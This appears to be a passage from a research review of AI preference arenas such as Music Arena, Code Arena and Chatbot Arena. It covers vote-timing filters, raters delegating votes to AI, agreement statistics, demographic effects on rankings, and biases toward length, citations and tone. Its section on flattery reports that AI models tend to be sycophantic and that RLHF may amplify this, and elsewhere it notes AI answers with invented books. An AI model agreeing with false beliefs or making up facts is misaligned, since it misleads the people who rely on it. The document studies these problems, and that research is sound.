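*Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes a site built on this idea. A visitor types a request, and the site presents two songs once both are ready. It hides their lengths so that voters don't favour the longer one. The voting buttons unlock after the visitor has played at least four seconds of each song. After voting, the visitor can write comments, and anyone who chose a winner can download that song. The download gives people a reason to choose the song they prefer, but it may also tempt someone who likes both equally to pick one instead of declaring a tie.

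Kim and colleagues publish the full log of one battle. The prompt asked for a Celtic punk song about Music Arena, so a member of the team may well have written the prompt. Song A lasted 192 seconds and song B lasted 30 seconds.

| What the voter did | Duration |
|---|---|
| Played song A | 22 seconds |
| Played song B | 30 seconds |
| Played song B again | Less than a second |
| Played song A again | 26 seconds |
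| Voted for A | About 1.5 seconds after pausing it |

The voter heard all of B and at most a quarter of A, but compared them with some care, returning to A before deciding. In written comments, the voter praised A's sound quality and B's lyrics, called the battle close, and mentioned that B was shorter. The site had hidden B's length, but the voter would have learned it by playing the 30-second song to the end.

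The log doesn't record when a listener jumps to another part of a song. The 49 seconds of A could be the first 49, or the opening followed by the final chorus. A voter who wanted to hear whether a song develops or just repeats itself would need to jump around, and the log can't show whether anyone did.

*Music Arena*, a set of conference slides by Chiang, Saito and colleagues (2025), reports that the median listening time on the site was three times as long for the first song as for the second. A rule that required similar listening times would discard many ordinary votes. The difference may be sensible, since someone who has spent a minute with one song may need only twenty seconds to hear that the other is worse, but it could also mean that people get bored.

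Four seconds is only 2% of a song as long as A, and the singing may not have started by then. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis runs a separate music arena that requires voters to listen to ten seconds of each song. Its *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology* says this rule makes votes reflect the whole output rather than a first impression, but most of the arena's songs last about three minutes, so ten seconds covers little more than the introduction. A stronger safeguard is that the company counts only votes from evaluators it has vetted towards the ratings, although the public can also vote.

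Music Arena has too few votes to discard them freely. *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) started with 2,800 Music Arena battle logs, covering 17 music models, and removed failed generations, ties and "both bad" votes. That left 1,340 battles, an average of fewer than ten for each possible pair of models. Adding a strict listening rule would leave very few. *TuneJury* (2026), a later study, had 3,060 pairs from the site.

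### How a time limit can delete the clearest losses

When one output is a chess game and the other is an error message, a voter can choose correctly in three seconds. An arena with a longer minimum voting time would wrongly classify that vote as careless.

In the earlier example, model A's pages fail 20% of the time. With failures counted as losses, it wins 480 of 1,000 battles and is 14 points behind. Suppose the operator deletes every vote cast in under 20 seconds, and this removes nine tenths of the votes on broken pages and none of the others. A would then have 480 wins in 820 battles. Its share would rise to 59% and it would move 60 points ahead, even though every deleted vote was correct.

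Nakamura and Imai warn about the same problem in survey experiments. If what people see can affect whether they pass an attention check, studying only those who pass can bias the result. In an arena, the outputs affect nearly every sign of attention. Voters scroll less on dull pages, click more on confusing ones, and stop listening to bad songs sooner.

Chi, Hsu and colleagues filtered votes from Code Arena, excluding ties and keeping 6,858 battles in which both websites had built successfully and the voter had taken between 60 seconds and ten minutes. These rules selected battles that people had probably examined, but they left no broken websites in the reward model's training data. When the researchers used the reward model to train another model to build websites, they had to add fixed penalties by hand, from −3.5 for a page that failed to display to −5 for submitting no site.

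Their time limits are also less precise than they seem. The clock runs from the AI's last message to the vote, so it can include time the voter spent doing something else. The median is 188 seconds. The ten-minute maximum removes some people who walked away, but it would also remove a careful voter who spent 15 minutes testing an online shop.

An operator can reduce this problem by checking the arena's log for failures. If the log shows that one page didn't build, a fast vote against it should count. A minimum voting time is safer when both outputs worked, although one may still be so much better that voters can decide quickly.

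It also helps to repeat the analysis with different time limits. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a survey of programmers, estimated that nobody could answer its questionnaire attentively in under four minutes; the median time was 9.8 minutes. Changing this limit did not make any significant result appear or disappear. An arena could do the same by publishing its ratings with and without fast votes. If a model gains 40 points when the fast votes are removed, the operator should look at those battles before deciding which rating to believe.

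### Excluding, weighting and requiring inspection

Even if a filter favours no model, it may remove too many good votes to be worth using. If *H* of *N* votes are attentive and the rest are coin flips, all *N* together are worth about *H*²/*N* attentive votes for deciding which of two closely matched models is better. For example, 1,000 votes that include 300 coin flips are worth about 490 attentive votes.

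| What the operator removes from the 1,000 votes | What the rest are worth, in attentive votes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 490 |
| Half the coin flips and 10% of the attentive votes | 509 |
| Half the coin flips and 20% of the attentive votes | 442 |
| All the coin flips and nothing else | 700 |

A mediocre filter for careless voters barely improves the results, and a slightly worse one makes them worse. Filtering helps more when careless voters all lean the same way, because removing them also reduces a bias that collecting more votes can't fix.

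Weighting doubtful votes makes better use of them than excluding them. Suppose the logs divide the 1,000 votes into 600 that are 95% attentive and 400 that are 32.5% attentive. Excluding the second group leaves as much information as 542 fully attentive votes would give. Weighting each vote by its chance of being attentive raises this to 584, because the doubtful group still contains 130 attentive votes. But the operator has to estimate those chances, and a formula that gives low weight to fast votes will still undercount obvious failures. Weights are also hard to explain to developers whose models have dropped in the ranking.

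Some arenas require people to inspect both outputs before they vote. Music Arena has a four-second listening minimum, and Code Arena makes voters preview both pages. These rules apply equally to every voter, and the arena doesn't have to guess which votes to trust or discard any already cast. However, they guarantee only that the outputs were available to see or hear. A bored visitor can start a song and look at another tab until the voting buttons unlock.

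A longer requirement also makes more people leave before voting. The operator can't recover the votes they would have cast, though it could restore votes it had excluded. If people leave more often when an output is slow or tedious, the arena will undercount losses for the models that produce such outputs. An arena should therefore record abandoned battles and let people vote immediately when a page has failed.

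For most public arenas, the best starting point is to require a short look at both outputs before voting, and to use the timing data for analysis rather than to delete votes automatically. An operator who pays for votes can reasonably be stricter, because paid raters expect tests and the operator can replace anyone who keeps failing them.

### Raters who hand the task to an AI

Paid raters have long had a reason to hurry, and many studies remove a lot of them. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), in which people rated AI answers, excluded about a quarter of its recruits through attention checks, minimum times and later screening. Such checks miss some careless raters and remove some careful ones, so the true share of careless raters could have been higher or lower.

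Raters can now ask an AI to do the work. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers about collecting written answers from crowd workers, and 44% said they had seen AI use in their data. Because this is the share of researchers who noticed it at least once, it can't be used to estimate how many workers do it. The most common warning signs were a distinctive writing style and unusually fast completion. *Cultivating Pluralism* removed raters for pasted explanations and suspected AI use, among other reasons.

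An AI's votes are harder to detect than random votes, because most attention checks test for things that an AI does well. It would prefer a working chess game to a blank page, give fairly consistent answers and write a fluent reason on request. Interaction logs are no longer good evidence that a voter is human either. The agents that Chi, Hsu and colleagues used could click, type, drag and scroll through a website for 30 steps. One simple version pressed visible buttons at random, which would fill a log with activity without any evaluation of the website.

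These votes would also distort a ranking differently. In the same study, the AI judge that gained most from these recordings agreed with the human voter in 69.1% of battles. Its other choices probably weren't random, since an AI judge may consistently choose certain layouts or features more often than people do. If many raters delegated to the same AI, their votes could reverse a close ranking, as votes based on the opening screen can.

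Volunteers have less reason to delegate their votes to an agent, because they aren't paid and often want to see the outputs themselves. Paid raters are more likely to delegate, and their employers can't rely on speed to detect this for long, since a rater can tell the agent to work slowly. A live conversation in which people explain a few of their choices would be harder to fake, but too expensive for more than a small sample.

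### What voters should know about the logs

Checking whether voters paid attention requires monitoring them, and the most informative logs are also the most intrusive. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which used mouse tracking to study how people read answers before choosing between them, warns that such data could identify participants. The researchers obtained consent and removed identifying details before analysis.

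Before a visitor's first battle, Music Arena shows a consent page that explains the research, what data the site collects and the plan to publish it. To recognise returning visitors without storing their internet addresses, the site adds a secret string of characters to each address and converts the result into a code that is very hard to reverse. The same address always produces the same code, so researchers can link one visitor's battles and spot suspicious patterns. But several people in a household may share a code, and someone who moves from home to a café gets a new one. Linking battles also creates a privacy risk, because a series of prompts can identify a person even if no single prompt does.

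*Cross-Centaur* let participants keep their data out of its public release, and ten did. For the Code Arena votes, Chi, Hsu and colleagues removed personal information and left out voters from the European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, possibly because of strict data protection laws there. The published data therefore contain almost no European preferences, although Europeans can vote on the site.

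BigCodeArena's log format can record the characters that a voter types into a generated app. A voter testing a sign-up form might enter a real name, an email address or a password used elsewhere without realising that the arena can read it. An operator judging attention needs to know only that the voter typed and when, so the script can count key presses without recording the characters.

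## How far do voters agree, and whose judgement do they represent?

Even careful voters disagree. The agreement rate is the share of battles on which two judges choose the same output. The judges may be two voters, a voter and an expert, or one voter on two days. A public arena usually can't calculate these rates, because visitors bring their own prompts and each battle gets only one vote. To measure agreement, researchers have to show old battles to people again, and a second judge has to guess what the person who wrote the prompt wanted.

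### From a split vote to an agreement rate

Suppose 80% of people prefer output A to output B. Two people chosen at random both pick A with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both pick B with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. They therefore agree only 68% of the time, even though 80% of people prefer the same output.

Two people who flip coins also agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

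κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, kappa is (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36. A kappa of 1 means the judges always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance.

| Share of people who prefer A | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people agree | 50% | 52% | 58% | 68% | 82% | 98% |
| Kappa, with chance at 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

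### Carelessness, close outputs or divided taste

If the votes on a pair split evenly, two voters agree half the time. The voters may be careless, the outputs may be about equally good, or half the voters may firmly prefer one output and half the other. More votes can help distinguish these explanations.

| Reason for the even split | One voter judges the same pair again | Two voters judge an obvious pair |
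|---|---|---|
| Careless voters | Same choice 50% of the time | Agree 50% of the time |
| Close outputs | Same choice about 50% of the time | Nearly always agree |
| Divided taste | Nearly always the same choice | Nearly always agree |

Real votes mix all three. But if everyone had the same taste, two people would agree about as often as one person agrees with their own earlier vote, provided they have forgotten it. How much more often people agree with themselves than with each other is therefore a rough measure of how much their tastes differ.

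Few studies measure both how often voters agree with each other and how often they repeat their own choices. *SciArena* measured both for its first votes, which came from recruited experts. A second expert from a similar field judged each example, and the original experts judged some of their own examples again after at least two weeks. The experts' preferences were stable over time.

Ordinary participants can be much less consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same chatbot answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Choices first marked "slightly better" were less stable than those marked "much better", as one would expect if many of the answers were close. Participants could also choose "about the same", so some changes may have been from a preference to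 a tie.

### Checking Chatbot Arena's votes against experts

Chiang and colleagues compared their voters' choices with those of two experts, both graduate students at Berkeley. They randomly selected 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, and another 160 between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts didn't know which model had written which answer. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

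The last column of the table is calculated from the win rates alone. For example, voters chose GPT-4-Turbo over Llama in 81% of battles and the first expert did so in 89%. Two judges who chose it at those rates, without regard to the individual answers, would agree 75% of the time.

| Judges | GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Actual agreement | Agreement expected from win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters and expert 1 | Llama-2-13B | 73% | 75% |
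| Voters and expert 2 | Llama-2-13B | 78% | 73% |
| The two experts | Llama-2-13B | 90% | 79% |
| Voters and expert 1 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 74% | 67% |
| Voters and expert 2 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 83% | 71% |
| The two experts | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 79% | 76% |

Chiang and colleagues concluded that the crowd's votes were of decent quality. The votes do identify the stronger model, but much of the agreement arises because voters and experts both usually preferred GPT-4-Turbo. There is weaker evidence that they recognised the same exceptions, when the other model gave a better answer. The expected agreement rates ignore ties, and they are too high if the win rates count a tie as half a win. With 160 battles, each actual agreement rate also has a margin of error of up to about seven points.

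The experts disagreed with each other mostly on prompts that had no single right answer. The researchers attribute the remaining gap between voters and experts mainly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. Voters put GPT-4-Turbo about 254 rating points ahead of Llama, while the experts put it 329 and 370 points ahead. Careless votes would also shrink the lead in this way.

Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, can be low even when judges rarely disagree, if one answer is much more common than the others. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked labels that an AI had assigned. They agreed 92.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.067. Nearly all the labels were correct, so chance alone would have produced about 92% agreement. It is best to report the agreement rate, kappa, and how often the judges chose each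 answer.

### Older measurements and the effect of ties

Researchers measured voter agreement before public AI arenas existed, because they were paying people for votes to train reward models. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), hired labelers compared summaries of Reddit posts and agreed with each other 72% of the time. On one set of summaries, they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The figures involving researchers exclude any pair on which either judge was indifferent.

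The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when the same model had written both summaries, about 80% of the time on the easiest pairs, and about 95% of the time on pairs they had discussed. Discussion probably revealed details that one person had missed, though the researchers may also have deferred to each other.

Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers still usually collected one vote per pair so they could cover more pairs with the same effort. Removing the labelers who agreed least with others didn't improve the reward model, so disagreement alone is a poor reason to discard someone's votes.

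OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 people to help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that these labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired without the test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The second group's higher rate is surprising because the test favoured applicants whose rankings matched the researchers' own. The instructions for the project's final evaluations allowed ties, so these rates may not be directly comparable with rates that exclude them.

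Counting ties can change an agreement rate a great deal. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to 80 questions. On the first answer in each conversation, two people agreed 63% of the time when a tie counted as a third choice, and 81% when the researchers left ties out. Leaving ties out also raises the agreement expected by chance from 33% to 50%. Corrected for chance, agreement is about 0.45 with ties and 0.62 without, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

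In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing the same research ideas made the same choice only 44% of the time, but they picked opposite winners only 10% of the time. In the other 46%, one person declared a tie and the other picked a winner. Some people declare ties more often than others. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, one judge never declared a tie and another did so on about a quarter of pairs. If an arena treats ties as evidence of equal quality, its results will partly reflect how willing its voters are to pick a winner.

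### Agreement on code, design and music

Agreement was among the highest when people compared programs. Zhuo and colleagues calculated kappas of 0.61 and 0.72 between BigCodeArena's original voters and the two programmers who rejudged their battles, and 0.67 between the programmers themselves. All three judges of a battle could run the code, and differences in taste matter little when a program crashes.

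Agreement on visual design was much lower. In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) had 20 professional designers judge the same 600 pairs of mobile app screens generated by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no option to declare a tie. On average, two designers agreed 62% of the time, with a kappa of 0.25, which is what would happen if the designers split 75–25 on every pair of screens. They agreed 72% of the time on forms but only 54% to 57% on login, camera, media player and terms screens.

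Differences in taste explain much of this disagreement. Peng and colleagues asked the designers to explain their choices on 106 pairs where votes had split almost evenly, and 13 designers did. Some thought dark colours looked premium, while others found light colours easier to read and more trustworthy. Some wanted to see more features at once, and others wanted a single obvious button.

The researchers also trained models to predict each designer's choices. A model trained on one designer's votes did better than a model trained on 20 times as many votes from the whole group. If the disagreements had been mostly random, the model with more data should have done better. Collecting more votes on such designs would therefore measure the split more precisely without producing a consensus.

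Written criteria can make people agree more. Five developers had to read guidelines before comparing web pages for *ComUICoder* (2026). They reached 0.88 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle more than two judges. The 20 designers in DesignPref reached 0.25 on the same measure. The pages in *ComUICoder* may also have differed more in quality, so the guidelines don't necessarily explain the whole gap. Guidelines also settle some questions of taste that a public arena leaves to its voters.

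Votes on music depend partly on which quality the listener is judging. In *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (2025), crowd workers compared 2,520 pairs of clips separately for sound fidelity and musicality, and gave the same verdict on both for only 61% of pairs. Two listeners who agree about the fidelity and musicality of each clip could therefore still vote differently, because one cares more about fidelity and the other about musicality.

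Individual music votes are hard to predict, but there is little evidence on exactly how hard. *TuneJury* compared its reward model with two of its authors, who tried to match the released votes on 30 pairs from Music Arena. The model did about as well. With 30 pairs, the margin of error is up to 18 points, so this is only a rough guide to how well people can match the votes.

### When voters agree on the wrong answer

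Suppose someone asks how much sugar an adult should eat. One answer gives the wrong limit in clear, confident prose, and the other gives the right limit clumsily. If 90% of voters prefer the first answer, two voters agree 82% of the time and kappa is 0.64. That is higher than most of the rates above, even though most of the voters chose the answer with the wrong limit.

*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) compared arena votes with correctness on prompts that had definite answers, including maths problems. Two AI models checked the answers, and the researchers kept the 2,143 battles on which the checkers agreed. People picked the correct answer as the winner only 74% of the time. The checkers may have made some of the same mistakes, but probably not enough to explain why voters missed so many correct answers.

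Voters often can't check an answer because they asked the question to learn something. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked 50 conversations and found errors in nine of the 12 responses that made factual claims. In two cases, the user had chosen the option with the most mistakes. Many of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books by real authors. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the AI until it made something up. The sample is too small to estimate how often people choose the less accurate answer, but it shows that a voter's knowledge can matter.

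Researchers can compare votes on programs with the results of software tests. *WebCraftBench* (2026) used tests to score pairs of web applications, and the higher-scoring one also won the human vote in 168 of 197 pairs (85%). Agreement rose above 90% when the scores were further apart. However, the votes came from the researchers' own copy of Code Arena, and six reviewers had checked every vote and corrected some. The result therefore suggests that careful judges prefer applications that pass tests, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary visitors, who may never find the faults that the tests detect.

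Some operators say explicitly that their votes measure preference rather than accuracy. *Search Arena* (2025), which describes an arena for models that search the web, doesn't treat the preferred answer as the correct one. Three experts rejudged 100 of its battles and agreed with the original voters 68% of the time, excluding ties, which is enough to show that people weren't voting at random. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) notes that Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government, also describes its ranking as a measure of preference. Measuring accuracy as well requires a separate check by people or tests that can establish the facts.

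### Who votes, and what they ask

Chatbot Arena's creators expected most of their voters to be AI hobbyists and researchers. In the data up to January 2024, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. Topics were more varied. When Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts into 600 groups, including poetry, coding, mathematics and medical questions, the largest group held only 1% of them. They warned that prompts on a chat website may still differ from those that businesses and specialists use in their work.

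A later release covers about 1.8 million battles up to August 2024. It records the language of each prompt, the models, the vote and a code based on the voter's network address, but not the voter's age, occupation or country. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* found that the most active 1% of these codes, about 4,000, cast 22% of the votes on pairs of unchanged models, roughly 70 votes each. A whole office can share one code, and one person can have several, so the number of very active people could be higher or lower than 4,000.

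The voters' standards also changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes in comparisons of the same two unchanged models rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had enough votes to compare 2023 with 2024 directly, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Returning voters became harsher, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote.

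When voters did pick a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start, even though their idea of an acceptable answer had changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* attributes that change to people getting used to better AI. The trend remained after the researchers adjusted for the language, length and difficulty of the prompts, but the released data doesn't include the prompts, so people may also have started asking harder questions in ways the adjustments missed.

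If voters become harsher over time, a ranking that uses "both are bad" votes as a fixed point for quality will make an unchanged model appear to get worse. The study proposes keeping some unchanged models in the arena, measuring how much harsher voters become towards them, and subtracting that change from other models' results. This correction reduced the average monthly rise for a model from 1.4 points to 0.2.

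### How the choice of participants changes a ranking

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) includes the information about people that Chatbot Arena's release lacks. The researchers paid 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to fill in a survey about themselves and then talk to AI models. Participants wrote their own prompts, received up to four answers, each from a different model, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects, where they expected people to disagree. They then converted the ratings into wins and losses and ranked 21 models.

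The ranking depended on who took part and what they talked about. Compared with the overall order, PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, Llama 7B fell seven among those in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven among those in Africa. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial topics but not when people could talk about anything, and the opposite was true of Claude 2.

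Some of these movements are probably due to chance. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 participants, the top ten models were barely separated, so a regional group of similar size could produce a different order even if its tastes matched everyone else's. The regional results are a good reason to collect more votes from each region, but they don't establish which model people in Africa or Asia prefer.

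GPT models ranked much lower in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena's data, even when the researchers applied the same ranking method to both. The participants differed, but so did their prompts and their reasons for taking part. PRISM also told every model to answer in 50 words or fewer, which may have hurt models that do best with longer answers. The two rankings therefore measure different things, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from who took part.

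Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. Other people tended to be less satisfied with the group's choice when it was all men than when it represented the whole population. Small groups were also more likely to pick a model that people liked less on average.

In the American sample, even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others. That is still well above the 25% expected from random choice. If the other three were equally strong, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that this model would win about 71% of battles against any one of them. It could therefore lead a pairwise ranking comfortably even though people preferred one of the other three models more than half the time.

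Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) looked for similar differences in a larger study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity, politics and country. Participants had to send at least three messages before comparing two models. Age made the most difference, moving a model by an average of 2.8 places from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among British people aged 55 or over.

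Many of the 28 models had similar scores, so a small difference in taste could move a model several places in the ranking. The researchers also work for Prolific, which supplies paid participants for studies like this one and benefits if people conclude that careful recruitment matters. Even so, the study's scale makes its results on age stronger evidence than PRISM's results on regions.

If an arena knows its voters' ages, it can give more weight to age groups with too few voters. Suppose 80% of voters are under 35 and prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, while older voters prefer A only 40% of the time. A wins 56% of the votes and leads by 42 rating points. If only 30% of the population is under 35, weighting the groups to match gives A 46% of the vote and puts it 28 rating points behind. Petrova and colleagues used census figures to adjust their ranking in this way. Chatbot Arena's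 released data can't support this adjustment, and weighting can't represent groups that never vote.

In two studies, most age groups ranked the models similarly. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which compared marketing ideas, found similar results for people from 25 to 64, with larger shifts only in groups with fewer than 200 judgements. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) found that people often disagreed about individual items, yet most age groups produced almost the same overall ranking. Individual differences can cancel out across many votes if they don't consistently favour one model.

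### Rankings from expert prompts

One way to address doubts about the crowd is to rank models using only votes from people who know the subject. Arena says its Expert leaderboard covers prompts by expert contributors, and it has separate leaderboards for occupational fields. According to LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, the expert ranking includes only the hardest prompts from expert users and separates the leading models more clearly. The analysis covered 139 highly rated models in December 2025.

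A hard prompt can separate good models even if the voter has no special knowledge, because easy prompts often produce two acceptable answers. Better separation is so only weak evidence of better judgement. A difficult medical question may come from a doctor who can spot a dangerous mistake, or from a student who copied it from a textbook and can't. Arena could test this by asking doctors to judge a sample of the medical battles again, then comparing how often they agree with the original voters on expert prompts and on ordinary ones.

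## What sways votes besides quality?

Even a doctor judging medical answers may prefer one because it is longer, tidier or more confidently worded. Features like these can win votes without making an answer more correct or useful. Their effect on votes is hard to measure because they often accompany real quality. For example, a model that writes longer answers may also explain more.

Most of the evidence comes from analyzing past votes to find which features winning answers share. These analyses can control for other measured features, but they can't rule out a cause that nobody measured. Experiments that change one feature and keep the rest of the answer the same give better evidence, but few researchers have run them.

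### Length and formatting

People tend to vote for longer answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), an analysis of Chatbot Arena votes, gives length a coefficient of 0.249, which is the amount that one unit of extra length adds to the logarithm of the odds of winning. If one unit is one standard deviation of the difference in length, as is usual in such analyses, an answer longer by that amount would win 56% of otherwise even matches, an advantage of about 43 rating points.

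For models that search the web, *Search Arena* reports a larger coefficient for response length, 0.334, which corresponds to a 58% win rate. On simple factual lookups, where a short answer is usually enough, the coefficient was only 0.156, or 54%.

Some of the preference for longer responses reflects a wish for detail. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they wanted from AI with how they rated its responses, and found that length carried more weight in the ratings than any other feature. In their own words, 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed responses, and only 7% asked for shorter ones. Participants who more often asked for shorter responses also gave length less weight in their ratings.

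Longer answers don't always win. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) describes an experiment in which people compared pairs of correct answers to maths and reasoning questions. One answer in each pair went straight to the solution and the other changed course along the way. People strongly preferred the shorter, direct answer, although the detours may have put them off more than the length did.

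In medicine, a preference for longer answers could be dangerous. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical cases were systematically longer and tended to score worse on the parts of a rubric that mattered most for safety.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to find the most consistent differences between paired answers. An AI model described each difference in words, and the researchers tested which ones predicted the vote between answers of equal length. They left out prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions. In Chatbot Arena's data, answers with headings, lists and bold text had a win rate 19 percentage points higher than answers without them. Refusing the request had the largest effect, lowering the win rate by 31 points.

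LMSYS found much smaller effects for formatting, with coefficients of 0.019 to 0.031. Its analysis controlled for the strength of the model that wrote each answer, while Movva and colleagues controlled only for length. If stronger models also use more headings and lists, some of the 19 points is due to the models' strength rather than their formatting.

Visual polish can also sway votes on other kinds of output. 3D Arena's voters, for example, preferred vivid objects to ones that animators could use more easily.

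### Citations that don't support the claim

A search model's answer usually includes links to its sources. Voters could use the links to check the answer, or could take them as a sign that somebody has already checked it.

*Search Arena* tested which kinds of citations were associated with winning votes. An AI system split the answers from about 800 conversations into claims, read the cited pages, and judged whether each page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The researchers then added the number of citations of each kind to the Bradley–Terry model.

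| Feature of the answer | Coefficient | Win rate in an otherwise even match |
|---|---|---|
| More citations of any kind | 0.209 | 55% |
| More citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 57% |
| More citations that are irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 | 57% |
| More citations that contradict the claim | Not significant | – |

Voters rewarded irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones. Links to technical sites, community blogs and social media slightly improved an answer's chances, while links to Wikipedia hurt them. The researchers found losing answers that cited Wikipedia articles too broad for the question, or too old for a question about recent news, so some voters evidently paid attention to what the answers cited.

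These results are correlations, and an answer with many citations may also contain more information. An AI system may also misjudge whether a page supports a claim. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat a win in a search arena as a sign that the citations are sound.

Researchers seem to judge citations differently. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, where 102 researchers judged answers to scientific questions and had access to the sources. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 points, while a similar increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8 points. Content that the other answer lacked added 4.2 points, and length had no significant effect.

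Researchers may be better at spotting padding in their own field. But SciArena also gave both models the same set of retrieved documents, so an extra citation there was less likely to add new information. Hou and colleagues found the same two preferences in a second dataset of only 169 comparisons, judged by people with PhD-level training.

### Confident and cheerful answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), an early experiment on tone, gave AI models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. One group of crowd workers scored each output's overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked its errors, and a third scored its assertiveness. The researchers checked 300 examples of each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

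In one study, crowd workers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive outputs. They thought cautious outputs contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness correlated with the quality score (0.68).

However, the instructions changed more than the tone. Models told to be cautious refused 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% normally, and tended to write less. Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals when they compared error rates, but shorter answers also contain fewer claims that could be wrong. The correlation with quality may run in both directions, since an answer's quality can make it sound more confident. The experiment is better evidence that a confident tone makes mistakes harder to notice than that it wins votes.

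Later findings on confidence vary with the audience and the subject. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users favoured definitive answers by 8 percentage points, and the paid workers behind Anthropic's HH data marked down uncertain or evasive answers by 14 points. But participants in PRISM, many of whom were discussing controversial subjects, marked down answers that asserted firm opinions by 8 points. People may want firm answers to practical questions, such as how to fix a boiler, but not on controversial subjects such as abortion.

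In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* examined how an answer's tone affects votes. An AI model sorted Chatbot Arena's answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. According to Arena, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, but only 54% of the time. Arena suggests this is because some visitors ask the AI to insult them and prefer the model that does it properly.

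These win rates probably overstate the importance of tone, because they don't account for differences in model strength. If the most cheerful models in early 2025 were also among the best, cheerful answers would win often even if voters didn't care about tone. When LMArena fitted tone together with model strength, length and formatting, the coefficients for tone ranged from −0.043 for negative to 0.029 for very positive, compared with 0.238 for length. The number of emojis had almost no effect.

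### Flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with people even when they are wrong. It differs from cheerfulness, because a cheerful answer can still correct the person who asked. Suppose someone asks why you can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. You can't, but a voter who believes the myth may prefer a sycophantic answer that explains how wide the wall is over an honest one that corrects the mistake.

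Arenas may be especially prone to rewarding sycophancy because the person who writes the prompt also votes. That helps when the request is for a poem or a web page, but someone with a false belief may put it into the prompt and then vote for the model that repeats it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that training on votes from prompt writers produces more sycophantic models than training on votes from independent judges. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual term for training a model on people's preferences.

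They haven't tested the conjecture, but an arena could do so by selecting prompts that contain a mistaken belief, showing the same pairs of answers to other people, and comparing their votes with the prompt writers' votes. The new voters would need to be a varied group, since some myths are so common that a second person would often believe them too.

### Position and speed

Position is the easiest influence to deal with. Voters may favour one position, as most did on Copilot Arena. If an arena always showed model A on the left, a habit of choosing the left-hand output would look like a preference for A.

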